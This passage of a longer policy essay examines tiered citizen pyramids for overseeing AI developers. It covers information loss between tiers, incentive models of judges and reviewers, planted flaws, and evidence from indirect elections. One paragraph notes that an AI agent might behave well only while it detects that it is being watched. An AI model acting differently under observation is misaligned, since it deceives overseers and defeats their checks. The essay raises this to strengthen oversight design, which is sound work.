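An example from the pandemic supports the sceptics. Housemates who trusted each other's honesty spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then began charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home, which greatly reduced the arguing. Since honesty was not the problem, the price helped by conveying how much a risk mattered to the others, which had been tedious to explain.

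Sceptics also worry that messages rise through a hierarchy because people readily repeat them, whether or not they are true. This would be a serious problem for complaints that travel up a pyramid. If each group of ten passes on its most gripping story, the story left after six rounds is the most gripping of a million. It could as easily be a rumour as a genuine warning.

On balance, the dispute gives designers of human pyramids little reason for confidence. The optimists' case depends on shared values and unlimited labour, and citizens who meet for a few hours a year have neither. A pyramid does avoid one of the sceptics' problems, because its lower tiers only have to understand the answer to a technical question well enough to judge the people who gave it, rather than solve pieces of the question and fit them together.

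### Records that any tier can open

The simplest remedy is to keep the original report where people in every tier can read it. Lumbroso argues that people then don't have to trust every intermediary to relay a reason accurately, because anyone with access can examine it directly. The record should state what would have changed the decision. For example, a judge might write that they approved a system for use in a hospital because it missed fewer than one tumour in a hundred, and that they would otherwise have rejected it. A reader several tiers away can check that condition against the test results. Lumbroso also recommends that every report list what its writer did not verify.

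Most of the evidence for this is indirect. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. In a later experiment, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. These experiments concern people judging AI, but delegates' explanations could easily have the same effect on constituents.

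Lumbroso's examples are anecdotes. In one, several AI systems built a mobile app for Lumbroso, who could not read the code but could check whether the app worked as intended. Lumbroso could read the technical reasons, but only someone else could verify them. Most citizens would be in the same position with a record about AI.

Open records make the tiers depend on whoever keeps the records not to alter or lose anything. Secrecy would also prevent some tiers from opening certain records. People must also read the records, and the relay players had trouble when a file was too long. Each record should therefore start with a single page that states the decision, the condition that would have reversed it, and what nobody checked.

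### Checks that skip tiers

A paid look at the original in Breitmoser's experiment is a check that skips tiers. Suppose each person looks at the original with probability c before passing a message on. Someone who looks starts afresh, and everyone else relies on the previous version. If P<sub>k</sub> is the chance that the message is still right after k handoffs, then

P<sub>k</sub> = (1 − e)[c + (1 − c)P<sub>k−1</sub>].

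In a long chain, this no longer falls towards zero but settles at

(1 − e)c / [1 − (1 − e)(1 − c)].

With e at 4% and c at one-sixth, roughly as in the experiment, accuracy settles at 80%. Without checks, it would drop to 50% after 17 handoffs and keep falling.

Checks near the end of a chain are the most useful, because a check by the last person removes all the earlier errors. Participants in the experiment did check most often in the last position. But checking there meant comparing two strings of characters, which anyone can do, whereas the people at the end of a pyramid's chain are the least able to understand an original report on AI.

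One way to get a first estimate of how much is lost between tiers would be to choose members of the lower tiers by lot and let them question a top-tier judge, with help from an independent expert. They would then compare the judge's answers with what their own delegates had told them. If 200 people did this in a year and about one in six reports turned out to be wrong, the true rate would probably be within five percentage points of that figure.

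These meetings would take time that judges need for judging. They would also depend on a fair draw, an honest expert, and visitors who could tell whether an answer was good or merely charming.

### Independent parallel reports

If one chain of six handoffs loses 16.7% of a report, two independent chains would both lose a given item only 2.8% of the time. Organisation researchers have considered similar ideas for decades. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger links between superiors and subordinates in organisations with 3 to 11 levels.

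A pyramid already contains parallel chains, because each member of the top tier reports to a different group. But all the members of a local group hear from the same delegate. Pairing the group with one from another branch would give its members a second account and require little more than an extra meeting.

The two accounts have to be independent. If both chains start from one summary, they both miss whatever that summary left out. They will also share any distortion that comes from delegates wanting to please their constituents. A report from someone the listeners cannot remove, such as an outside auditor, would be a better test for this. When two accounts disagree, somebody has to find out which is right, so parallel reports work best together with an open record.

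### AI summaries between tiers

An AI system could write a separate summary for each tier directly from the original record, with suitable length and difficulty. This would replace six handoffs with one.

The most relevant evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps small groups find common ground. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts possible group statements, predicts how each person would rank them, and returns the one that would win a vote. Participants then criticise that statement and the system revises it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped build the system, report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and that it took seconds instead of minutes.

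The system at first represented majority and minority views in proportion, but after the round of criticism it gave the minority too much weight. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that people cannot easily see how a language model reaches its output, which may make the result seem less legitimate.

A tool like this could work well for passing opinions about values up the pyramid, because people know their own opinions and can tell whether a summary is fair. It is less suitable for passing technical verdicts down, because it chooses the statement that people are most likely to endorse. An accurate report on an AI system may be unwelcome, and choosing for endorsement would automate the distortion that delegates are already tempted to introduce. A summariser for verdicts would need to be judged on how accurately it reflects the record.

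It would also create a shared weakness. A delegate's mistake misleads only the people below them, but a mistake in a central summary could reach 100 million people on the same day. The public would also depend on one AI system to learn what people had found out about another. It would be safer to use summarisers from several companies, none of which made the system under review, and to have people compare a random sample of summaries with the record. If they checked 300 summaries and found no serious omissions, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all summaries had one, assuming they would recognise one.

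## Giving every overseer a reason to check

Open records and accurate summaries help only if somebody studies them. A delegate may need hours to read a judge's evidence but only a minute to approve it unread, and constituents usually see the same approval either way.

Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. An agent works less hard than the principal wants because the principal cannot see the effort. It differs from *adverse selection*, in which the principal picks the wrong agent. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, suggests that parliamentary systems may be well suited to dealing with adverse selection but are less certain to solve moral hazard.

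Strøm analyses parliamentary government as a *chain of delegation* that runs from voters to legislators, then to ministers and civil servants. In its pure form, each principal delegates to one agent, or to several who don't compete, and each agent answers to one principal. Pivato's pyramid fits this pattern because each delegate answers to only one group, but in Foldvary and Minola's version, councils at several levels can remove the same person.

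A longer chain still leaves open who checks the last checker. Bendor and Swistak (2024), in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, prove that if everyone in a finite organisation has a reviewer, the reviews must form a loop, because following them from one reviewer to the next eventually leads back to someone already on the path. In a pyramid, the judges of AI answer to tier 6, and so on down to the public. Members of the public answer only to each other, through their power to expel people from a group. A group will rarely expel a neighbour for choosing a delegate carelessly, so the chain ultimately depends on the public's own interest in good oversight.

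### A model of hidden effort

In *Oversight and Hierarchies*, Landa and Le Bihan (2015) ask when such a chain can make an agent work hard even though the public knows nothing about the agent's job. Their working paper is unfinished and lacks a conclusion and several proofs. Landa's curriculum vitae (2020) lists another working paper with Le Bihan, *Vertical Oversight and Bureaucratic Waste*, which may develop the same ideas.

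The model is about people overseeing people. Applied to AI, the agent is the company that builds or runs the system, here called the developer. With two overseers, a *judge* oversees the developer and a *reviewer* oversees the judge. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer learns whether conditions are good or bad, for example whether the system's task is easy or hard to make safe. It then works carefully or carelessly.
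2. The judge decides whether to pay for an investigation, which may reveal both the conditions and the developer's effort, or nothing. The judge then keeps or dismisses the developer.
3. The reviewer sees that verdict and decides whether to investigate too. This is more likely to succeed if the judge's investigation did. The reviewer then keeps or dismisses the judge.
4. The public sees whether the system succeeded or failed, and keeps or dismisses the reviewer.

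Careful work makes success more likely but never certain. The overseers care only about keeping their posts and how much effort investigating takes. A seven-tier pyramid has six such overseers. The judge is in tier 7, and the public directly controls only tier 2.

Landa and Le Bihan put one person at each level, but in a pyramid a group of about ten would share the reviewer's job. Each member may hope someone else will read the file. If reading it costs one member $50 of time and is worth $10 to each of the ten, the group gains $100 from $50 of work, but no member gains by volunteering. Groups could avoid this by taking turns.

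### Why one overseer is not enough

Without overseers, the public can only keep the developer after a success and dismiss it after a failure. This gives the developer little reason to work carefully in bad conditions, when it will probably fail anyway.

Landa and Le Bihan prove that with a single judge as overseer, no amount of pay can make the developer work carefully in both good and bad conditions. If the developer did, an investigation would tell the judge only whether conditions were good or bad, and the judge would pay to learn that only if it could change the verdict.

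The public can give the judge a reason to investigate by keeping judges who either kept a developer that succeeded or dismissed one that failed. The judge will then keep the developer when conditions are good and dismiss it when they are bad, because failure is more likely then. But if the developer will be dismissed in bad conditions however carefully it works, it will stop working carefully in them.

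Alternatively, the public could ignore the verdict and keep the judge after any success. The judge could then be fair to the developer, but would have no reason to investigate. The public therefore can't reward the judge for investigating without also discouraging honest verdicts.

### How a second overseer resolves the conflict

With two overseers, the public can apply the matching rule only to the reviewer. The public keeps a reviewer who kept the judge before a success or dismissed the judge before a failure. This gives the reviewer a reason to investigate, because knowing the conditions and the developer's effort helps predict the outcome.

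The reviewer keeps the judge only after finding that the developer worked carefully in good conditions, and otherwise dismisses the judge, including when the reviewer finds nothing. The judge therefore wants the reviewer to find something, and has a reason to investigate first because that makes a finding more likely. The judge's verdict on the developer does not affect whether the judge stays, so the judge is free to keep a careful developer even in bad conditions and to dismiss a careless one.

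An example with made-up numbers shows that these incentives can be compatible. Suppose conditions are good 40% of the time. Careful work succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones, and careless work succeeds half as often. The judge's investigation works 80% of the time. The reviewer's works 90% of the time when the judge's works and 30% when it does not. Each investigation costs $2,000, and careless work saves the developer $40,000.

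| | Chance of staying after doing the work | Chance of staying after skipping it | What staying must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100% | 20% | $50,000 |
| Judge | 31.2% | 12% | about $10,400 |
| Reviewer | 74.7% | 56% | about $10,700 |

Each figure in the last column is the cost of the work divided by the extra chance of staying. For the judge, $2,000 of work raises the chance of staying by 19.2 percentage points, so the post must be worth at least $2,000 / 0.192.

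The reviewer's behaviour must also be rational. A careful developer succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% in bad ones, so the reviewer should keep the judge in good conditions and dismiss the judge in bad ones. A reviewer who learns nothing about the conditions should also dismiss the judge, because the overall success rate is 44%. Everyone is then doing the best they can, and the developer works carefully in all conditions.

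The three posts must be worth about $71,000 in total. Without overseers, staying would have to be worth $400,000 to the developer, because in bad conditions careful work raises the chance of success by only ten percentage points.

The arrangement is also harsh. In the example, a judge who does everything right still loses the post 69% of the time, usually because conditions were bad. Able people might refuse such a job, and those who took it would have little time to gain experience.

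The honest verdicts are fragile too. The judge neither gains nor loses from a dishonest verdict, so a slight liking for the developer or a small bribe could be enough to produce one. Voters would also have to ignore whether they agreed with the judge's verdict on the AI, which would be difficult after a controversial approval.

### When further tiers help

A third overseer takes over predicting the outcome for the public. The reviewer can then keep the judge whenever the developer turns out to have worked carefully, whether conditions were good or bad. In the example, a diligent judge now stays 78% of the time instead of 31%, and the judge's post needs to be worth only about $4,200. The harsh rule now applies to the reviewer, who is two steps from the public.

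If the third overseer's investigation also costs $2,000 and works as often as the reviewer's, that post must be worth about $27,800. The three overseers' posts must then be worth twice as much in total as the two were. The extra tier saves money only if its investigations cost less than about $450 each. Delegates near the public would spend much less time than judges, so their checks could plausibly be cheap, but cheap checks would probably also find less.

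Landa and Le Bihan find that two overseers can secure any level of effort that six can. More tiers may make incentives cheaper or fairer, but a long chain needs another justification, such as better selection.

Another of their results counts against open records, because the judge has less reason to investigate if the reviewer can discover the truth without the judge's help. In the two-overseer example, if the reviewer's investigation depended entirely on the judge's, the required value of their posts would fall from $21,100 to $18,500. The saving is modest and the model assumes that nobody passes on a distorted report, so independent access to the evidence is probably worth the extra cost.

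### When overseers see the outcome first

In Landa and Le Bihan's model, overseers who wait for the outcome before deciding whom to keep never investigate. If the system has already failed when the reviewer decides whether to keep the judge, the reviewer knows which decision will please the public and can make it without opening the file. The judge can do the same with the developer, so the developer faces the same incentives as if there were no overseers. In the example, staying must again be worth $400,000 to the developer.

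A judge who sometimes learns the outcome before deciding whether to investigate weakens the developer's incentives, though less than one who always does. If the judge learned it half of the time, staying would have to be worth about $89,000 to the developer instead of $50,000. This effect depends on investigation being costly. When one overseer can see the developer's effort at no cost, also knowing the outcome strengthens the developer's incentives.

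Groups in a pyramid could reduce the problem by writing down their assessment of a judge's work before they learn how the cases turned out, then comparing it with the outcomes. If a group praised a judge's careful reasoning and later learned of a failure, it would at least have evidence against blaming the judge for bad luck.

### Does the model carry over to AI?

The most serious obstacle is that AI systems usually work. Landa and Le Bihan show that no overseer investigates if even careless work in bad conditions succeeds at least half the time. Suppose an AI system is safe in 99% of uses after careful development and in 98% after careless development. A reviewer who always bets on success without reading anything will be right at least 98% of the time.

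The dividing line is one-half because the public can only keep or dismiss people, but paying them for correct predictions could move it. If a correct prediction of failure earned 19 times as much as a correct prediction of success, predicting success would earn more on average only when its chance was above 95%. To set the bonus, however, the organisers would need to know roughly how often systems fail.

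Rejection causes another difficulty because nobody sees how a rejected AI system would have turned out. In the model, the public does see how the developer's work turned out, even after the judge dismisses the developer.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies a similar problem in a mathematical model of people checking AI output. A checker receives a reward R whenever the final answer is correct, and the AI is wrong with probability p. Extra effort earns the checker money only when there is an error to catch, so its value is proportional to R × p. As the AI improves, p falls, and R has to rise to keep that effort equally worthwhile.

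Suppose catching half the errors costs the checker $12.50 of effort per task, and that this cost rises with the square of the share caught. To motivate that much checking, the reward must be $500 per task if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $50,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the required pay rises without limit as errors become rarer, though more complicated rules may slow the growth.

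Their solution is to plant errors. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the checker earns $1,000 for correcting one, the same checker again catches half the errors, however reliable the AI is. The bonuses average $25 per task. Ordinary test cases with known answers would not work, because the AI gets most of those right too. The planted errors also have to look natural, since a checker who recognises them can check everything else less carefully.

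So in a pyramid, planted flaws would give judges a reason to keep looking for problems in systems that almost always work, as well as helping groups find good judges.

#### Whether overseers have enough to lose

In the two-overseer example, each overseer's post has to be worth about five times the cost of an investigation. Pivato would pay delegates their previous wage for the hours they serve, so they would be almost no worse off without the post. A tier-2 delegate who normally earns $25 an hour would receive $400 a year for 16 hours of work, and could earn the same elsewhere.

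If such a delegate spent eight of those hours on checking, at a cost of $200, the post would need a premium of about $1,000. Paying this to ten million people would cost $10 billion a year, compared with about $14 billion in total in Pivato's estimate at an average wage of $50,000. Prestige, the hope of promotion and the wish to do a job well might replace much of that money, but nobody has measured how much delegates in a pyramid would value them.

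Dismissal is even less of a threat when harms take years to appear. If judges serve for two years and a system's harms appear after five, most of the judges who approved it will already have left. A judge can also lose no more than the post, so the penalty is the same for an embarrassing error as for an irreversible catastrophe.

#### Whether investigation reveals anything

An overseer's effort is useful only if it reveals something. In the example, if the judge's investigation worked 20% of the time instead of 80%, staying would have to be worth $200,000 to the developer instead of $50,000. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because people in its user studies who checked a record of an AI agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change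 their accuracy.

These participants answered set questions, which is very different from judging whether a system is safe. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds this weakness across the field, where most work is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

Overseers may also hand the work to an AI system. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, let an AI do it, or let an AI do it and check the result. With the paper's illustrative values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A moderately efficient worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors benefits most from accepting its answers unchecked, because this saves effort. The worker's benefit in the model rises from 2.0 to 3.1, while the institution's falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

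Huang and colleagues find that small differences in the ability to check can cause abrupt changes in behaviour. If judges behave the same way, a slightly better AI assistant could suddenly make it worthwhile for many of them to stop doing their own work. Their constituents might notice no change in the verdicts until a serious error was discovered.

#### Whether dismissal works on an AI

The threat of dismissal makes sense for a company, which loses revenue when the top tier withdraws its system, but it is less clear what the threat means for the system itself. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to change an AI agent's incentives must either understand what motivates it or assume that it responds to incentives as people do.

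*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes treating long-running AI agents as if they valued keeping their role, without claiming that they have a personal stake in it. Researchers can measure whether an agent behaves this way, but a result for one system may not hold for the next, and a system might behave well only while it detects that someone is watching. It would be safer to direct the threat at the company and control the system by technical means, such as restricting its access.

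### Fixed terms, recall and outside auditors

Constituents are most likely to recall a judge after an accident, when they already know the outcome and have no reason to investigate, or after a verdict they dislike. This weakens recall as an incentive, although it seems to be the strongest one because constituents can use it at any time. Judges who can be recalled for these reasons learn to anticipate public opinion. Such recalls also undermine the two-overseer arrangement, which works only if a judge's verdict on the developer does not affect the judge's own future.

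A fixed term protects unpopular verdicts and allows more evidence to build up before constituents decide. But a judge who doesn't want another term has nothing to lose. Paying part of the salary several years later, according to how many planted flaws the judge caught, would preserve some incentive until the end.

Constituents could combine the two by keeping recall for misconduct, including neglect. To detect neglect, they could draw past cases at random and question the judge about the evidence. If a judge had skipped one file in five, five cases would include at least one skipped file 67% of the time, and ten cases would 89% of the time. A judge who had not opened a file would probably struggle with simple questions about it, such as which test gave the most worrying result.

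Outside auditors advise the public but cannot dismiss anyone. Landa and Le Bihan argue that a single auditor adds nothing, for much the same reason as a single overseer. Two auditors can help, although the draft states this result without proof and only for investigations that always work. Under that assumption, the posts in the example would have to be worth about $110,000 in total with two auditors and $55,000 with two overseers.

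Real auditors have incentives that this comparison leaves out. They may have a reputation to protect and other clients to lose, and an audit firm can still be in business when a delayed harm appears. Auditors could also do jobs that delegates would struggle to do themselves, such as planting flaws, keeping the answers secret and drawing the cases for questioning, while the groups would still decide whom to keep.

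More checking is not always better. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2020) reports a field experiment with 600 government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Shifting authority to the officers from their monitors reduced the prices the officers paid by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had an effect mainly where the monitor did not cause delays.

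Buying supplies is much less risky than approving AI systems, and an officer's mistakes are easier to correct. But judges who fear blame may also find it safest to postpone a decision. Constituents should therefore ask how long each case took and what the judge learned from the extra time.

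## What indirect elections show about accountability

Indirect elections show what some real chains of overseers did, not just what a model predicts they might do if its assumptions hold. State legislatures once chose US senators, village councils in western India chose their presidents, and regional assemblies in Indonesia chose governors and mayors. In each case, one tier of delegates stood between the public and the official until a reform let the public elect the official directly. The evidence comes from people choosing other people or public works, not from people judging AI.

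### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of places with and without direct elections for an official can mislead, because whoever chose each place's system often did so for a reason that also affects the results. Pakistan's military government chose indirect elections when it set up local councils in 2000. *Democratic Deepening or Elite Persistence?* (Heinze, 2025) cites an account that the government feared direct elections would produce real politicians who could challenge it. If the officials then turned out to be weak, the cause might be the government's wish for weak officials rather than the voting method.

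Gaebler and Roesel (2019), in *Do Direct Elections Matter?*, describe further problems with studying electoral reforms. Governments often change other rules at the same time, such as the length of terms or the grounds for dismissal. Different people may stand for office under the new system. Some reforms take effect in each place only when the current official's term ends. This makes the timing look accidental, but a government can still change it by pushing an official into early retirement.

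A fair comparison therefore needs something outside politicians' control to decide which places get which system, while all the other rules stay the same. Most constitutional changes don't meet these conditions, which may be why findings on public spending are so inconsistent. Gaebler and Roesel cite four studies in which directly elected officials spent more than appointed ones, three in which they spent less, and one that found no difference.

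### Whose wishes officials follow

Until 1913, state legislatures elected US senators. The 17th Amendment then gave that power to voters. Gailmard and Jenkins, in *Agency Problems and Electoral Institutions*, treat the old legislatures as expert intermediaries. Legislators followed politics as part of their job, so they knew more than voters about the candidates and what a sitting senator was doing in Washington. They could hold a senator closely to a standard, but the standard was their own, and it could differ from the public's because voters had only loose control over legislators.

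After the amendment, voters could judge senators by their own standard, but with less information. Gailmard and Jenkins therefore predicted that senators would match their states better on average (*responsiveness*) and also have more freedom to depart from what their states wanted (*discretion*).

The test of the first prediction compared senators' voting records with their states' politics in presidential election years from 1872 to 2004. It used the Democratic share of a state's presidential vote as a proxy for how liberal the state was, and a standard score based on Senate votes to place each senator on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Before the amendment, senators' scores differed sharply between states just left of the political centre and states just right of it. A state that leaned slightly left had senators about as extreme as those of a state that leaned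 far left. After the amendment, the change was more gradual, and states that leaned slightly to one side more often had moderate senators.

The pattern also appeared when Gailmard and Jenkins looked only at 1880 to 1932, leaving out 1912 and 1916. The published version of the study, *Agency Problems, the 17th Amendment, and Representation in the Senate* (Gailmard and Jenkins 2009), found no similar change in the House of Representatives, whose election rules stayed the same. A general trend in American politics would probably have affected both chambers.

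Schiller and Stewart (2013), in *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment*, are much less impressed by direct election. They collected records of 752 Senate elections held in state legislatures between 1871 and 1913, including 577,042 individual votes, and compared them with recent elections by popular vote.

| | Indirect elections, 1871–1913 | Direct elections, recent years |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting senators who won when they sought re-election | 70% | 91% (2012) |
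| Held elected office before | Over 80% of winners | Nearly 88% of sitting senators (2007–2009) |
| Estimated spending per election, in 2012 dollars | $12.6 million | About $35 million (2012) |
| Bills introduced per senator, in ten states | 76 | 35 (since 1993) |
| Committees per senator, in ten states | 6 | 4 (since 1993) |

Schiller and Stewart conclude that the Senate is now even less responsive to voters than it was under indirect election. The table supports this only weakly, because much else changed in the century between its two columns. They acknowledge, for example, that senators once introduced many bills to grant pensions to individuals and that the Senate has since cut the number of committees. The older spending figure comes from only three contests, including Montana's in 1899, in which two rival mine owners reportedly spent over $1 million between them.

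Gailmard and Jenkins have the better evidence on whether the amendment changed how senators voted, since they compare senators with their own states and check the result against the House. Their measures are still crude, because a presidential vote reflects the candidates as well as the state's politics. Also, 29 or 30 states had already passed primary laws that worked somewhat like direct election. But Schiller and Stewart are probably right that reformers expected too much. Direct election did not keep money out of Senate contests, and party loyalty stayed strong. Under the old system, 98% of winners came from the party that controlled the legislature. In 2012 exit polls from 14 states, 93% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans voted for their own party's candidate.

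### How tightly the middle tier holds an official

Gailmard and Jenkins measured discretion by how differently senators from the same state voted. These senators faced the same public, so a large gap between their votes suggests that the state did not constrain them much. The main estimate, converted from its logarithmic scale, implies that the typical gap grew by roughly 28% after the amendment.

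Made-up numbers can illustrate Gailmard and Jenkins's trade-off. Suppose state legislatures' wishes explained 70% of the variation in senators' votes before the reform, while voters' wishes might explain only 50% afterward because voters could not watch as closely. The other 20 points would then depend on senators' own opinions, their party leaders or the supporters who helped them win. Gailmard and Jenkins cannot tell which of these filled the gap.

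A pyramid is meant to provide the tight control that state legislatures had over senators. But Schiller and Stewart's records raise doubts about how the legislatures achieved it. More than two-thirds of state legislators served only one term, usually two years, while senators served six. By the time a senator sought re-election, most of the legislators who had chosen them were gone, and their successors had not heard the original promises. Party leaders may have been largely responsible for remembering those promises, and perhaps for choosing the senators.

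The same could happen in a pyramid with frequent recalls. In the seven-tier example, a seat in tier 6 would change hands about every ten months if a group left to itself would replace its delegate every four years and each replacement had a 10% chance of triggering another one tier up. After two years, only about one in twelve of the people who chose a judge would still be in the judge's group. The group would need a written record of why it chose the judge and what the judge had promised.

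### When the middle tier answers to someone else

State party leaders may have controlled some of the legislators who chose senators. Gailmard and Jenkins argue that this does not affect their theory, because these leaders also knew much more about politics than voters did. Heinze studied villages in Maharashtra, a state in western India, where local elites often told the intermediaries what to do.

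Village councils there have 7 to 17 members, whom voters elect in small wards. For most of the system's history, the members then chose a president from among themselves. In July 2017 the state government switched to direct election of presidents by the whole village, and in early 2020 a new government switched back. Each village's election date depended largely on when its council had been founded, in some cases as early as 1869, and on arbitrary scheduling by officials in distant Mumbai. The state announced the change less than a month in advance, so villages had little chance to choose their system. Villages that elected presidents directly were similar in size, remoteness and caste composition to those that elected them indirectly.

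Heinze and colleagues surveyed 604 councils between 2020 and 2022. Heinze also digitised the resignation records of a district with more than 1,300 villages. The table gives the difference between villages with direct elections and those with indirect elections.

| Measure | Change under direct election, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Observer judged the president the most influential person in a discussion with other officials | +15.1 |
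| President claimed to be the main decision-maker at the monthly council meeting | +11.4 |
| President owned land | +15.5 |
| President belonged to the dominant Maratha caste | +9.8 |
| President was a man | +16.0 |
| President said that a rich, unelected landowner influenced the council | −8.3 |
| President won without an opponent | −28.1 |
| A president resigned, according to official records in one district | −13.8 |

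Directly elected presidents had more real authority, but they came more often from the groups that had always run the villages. Heinze argues that indirect election let powerful families rule through stand-ins, and that direct election made this so uncertain that the families ran for office themselves.

Indirect election helped the landowners in three ways. A local landowner typically controlled a neighbourhood of about 50 to 200 people and dealt with them daily, so he could fairly easily get a dependent elected to the council. The council members then chose the president in private, where the landowners could pressure them. If a president resigned, the same members chose the next one, so rival families could take turns. In one village, the families' leaders met in a temple before the election and split the five-year presidency among three candidates, giving them one year, three years and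 one year. One leader said of a poor man chosen from a lower-ranking caste, "He never disobeys my word."

Heinze also telephoned presidents who had reported a resignation. Of the 87 who responded, 82% said that members of the local elite had decided on the resignation. Their answers matter because a resignation or an uncontested election can also have an innocent explanation, such as illness or genuine agreement. The measures of elite status are indirect too, since owning land does not prove membership in a ruling family.

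A pyramid has all three features. Its groups are even smaller than a ward, they choose delegates privately, and recall lets the same people install a replacement. An employer with influence over six members of a group of ten could install a delegate and replace them before they became independent. Pivato's groups would offer some protection, because members could leave or meet online with people who live elsewhere. Organisers could also publish every resignation and uncontested choice, and privately question a sample of the people involved, as Heinze did.

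Restricting who can stand may help more. Some presidencies in Maharashtra are open only to Scheduled Castes, groups at the bottom of the caste order. Heinze found suggestive evidence that presidents gained authority and faced less interference where direct election coincided with such a quota. But the old elites did not always accept the result, and one president from these castes said a local boss had threatened to kill her family. The equivalent restriction in a pyramid might be to exclude people with financial ties to AI developers.

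### Does direct election produce better work?

None of these studies measured competence directly. They looked at rougher signs, such as experience or results.

The expert legislatures did not clearly choose more experienced senators than voters did. Schiller and Stewart found that under both systems, most senators had previously held elected office. Gailmard and Jenkins cite an earlier study by Crook and Hibbing, which found that senators were more likely to have government experience after the amendment. Experience is a poor measure of judgement, but these findings don't support the idea that an extra tier selects abler people.

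Gaebler and Roesel examined county elections in Brandenburg, a state in eastern Germany with an unusual rule for choosing the head of a county government. A candidate must win a majority of the votes cast, and those votes must come from at least 15% of all eligible voters. If the winner falls short of this quorum, the county council chooses instead. In the elections they studied, which began in 2010, five of the 14 counties reached the quorum and nine missed it. In Havelland, the leading candidate was 175 votes short.

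Close to the threshold, bad weather or a local festival could decide which system a county got. The official's powers and term length were the same under both systems, so Gaebler and Roesel avoided most of the usual problems of comparing the two.

The study covers monthly unemployment, building permits and business registrations from 2009 to 2017. Long-term unemployment improved under directly elected heads by about a third of a standard deviation of its year-on-year changes. On average, there was no clear effect on short-term unemployment, building permits or net business registrations. The contrast between long-term and short-term unemployment makes the finding more believable, because counties help run the service for people who have been out of work for more than a year, while a federal agency deals with everyone else. The drop in long-term unemployment began about two and a half years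 after an official took office, which might be how long it takes to reorganise a job centre.

The result held in the eight counties within three percentage points of the quorum. There was also weak evidence that directly elected heads in those counties issued fewer building permits, so they may have moved staff to the work voters cared about most.

Better candidates do not seem to explain the difference. In six of the nine counties that missed the quorum, the council appointed the person who had won the public vote anyway, and leaving out the other three did not change the result. Gaebler and Roesel suggest that directly elected leaders feel a stronger obligation to voters. But they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not measure how the leaders felt. Candidates who reached the quorum may already have been more energetic or popular. With only 14 counties, a few unusual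 people could also account for much of the difference.

The study also provides little evidence about recall, because both kinds of official served eight-year terms and voters could remove either kind by referendum. It therefore tests the effect of who chooses an official, while a pyramid also changes who can dismiss one. If accountability depends on officials feeling obliged to their voters, members of the top tier might feel obliged mainly to the ten people in their tier-6 group.

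### Whether people accept the outcome

A fair process can make people more willing to accept the same decision. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) tested this in 49 Indonesian villages, and it is the only study here that assigned the decision method at random.

The villages were applying for money from a national programme that paid for roads, irrigation, water supplies and similar works. Each could propose two projects, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. In every village, small hamlet meetings first drew up lists of ideas in the same way. In some villages, a meeting of village leaders and, typically, 9 to 15 hamlet representatives then chose from the list. In the others, all adults could vote on the general project and all women could vote on the women's project. About 80% of villagers voted, 20 times as many as usually attend the meetings, according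 to MIT News.

Voting changed villages' choices much less than it changed people's opinions of them. It had no effect on the type of general project that villages chose. It moved women's projects to poorer parts of the village, but the type of women's project moved closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that this was probably because leaders had more influence over the lists of ideas in the poorer hamlets.

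Satisfaction rose sharply for both projects. Villagers who could vote were 18 percentage points more likely to say that a project would benefit them, and more of them said they would contribute labour or materials. The difference remained after Olken controlled for which project the village had chosen and whether it matched each person's wishes. Olken also found no systematic evidence that village leaders had bought goodwill with favours.

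People can become much happier with a process that makes nearly the same decisions as before, so public satisfaction with a pyramid would not show that its judges of AI were any good. Olken's villagers voted on the project itself, while most people in a pyramid vote only for a neighbour, several steps away from any verdict. Nobody knows whether choosing a delegate would have a similar effect on satisfaction. If it does not, the organisers could put some questions of value to a direct public vote, such as how much risk to accept from AI in hospitals.

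In 2005, Indonesia also began to let voters directly elect governors, mayors and regents (the heads of rural districts), whom regional assemblies had previously chosen. Regions switched at different times for historical and institutional reasons, so Al Izzati, Dartanto and colleagues were able to compare them in *Direct Elections and Trust in State and Political Institutions*. Direct election increased trust in every state and political institution they studied except the police and political parties. But trust increased only in districts with little or no hostility during the election, and people's well-being hardly changed.

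Letting people vote apparently raised their trust in the institutions only when the contest was peaceful. The study does not show that the institutions deserved the extra trust. An earlier review, *Direct elections and responsiveness in Indonesia* (Strachan, 2014), concluded that it was difficult to establish whether direct elections were the main reason officials were responsive to citizens.

Indonesian politicians are still arguing about whether to return to indirect regional elections. In June 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a petition to change the system and held that the people must elect regional heads directly (CNN Indonesia, *Putusan MK*, 2026). Observers thought the ruling effectively settled the matter (Lai, *Political parties respect court ruling upholding direct regional elections*, 2026). Yet by the end of November Bahlil Lahadalia, the chair of the Golkar party, was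 proposing that regional assemblies choose the officials again. *Bahlil Usulkan Pilkada lewat DPRD, Pengamat* (Hikmatiar, 2026) quotes an observer who thinks only party elites would benefit.

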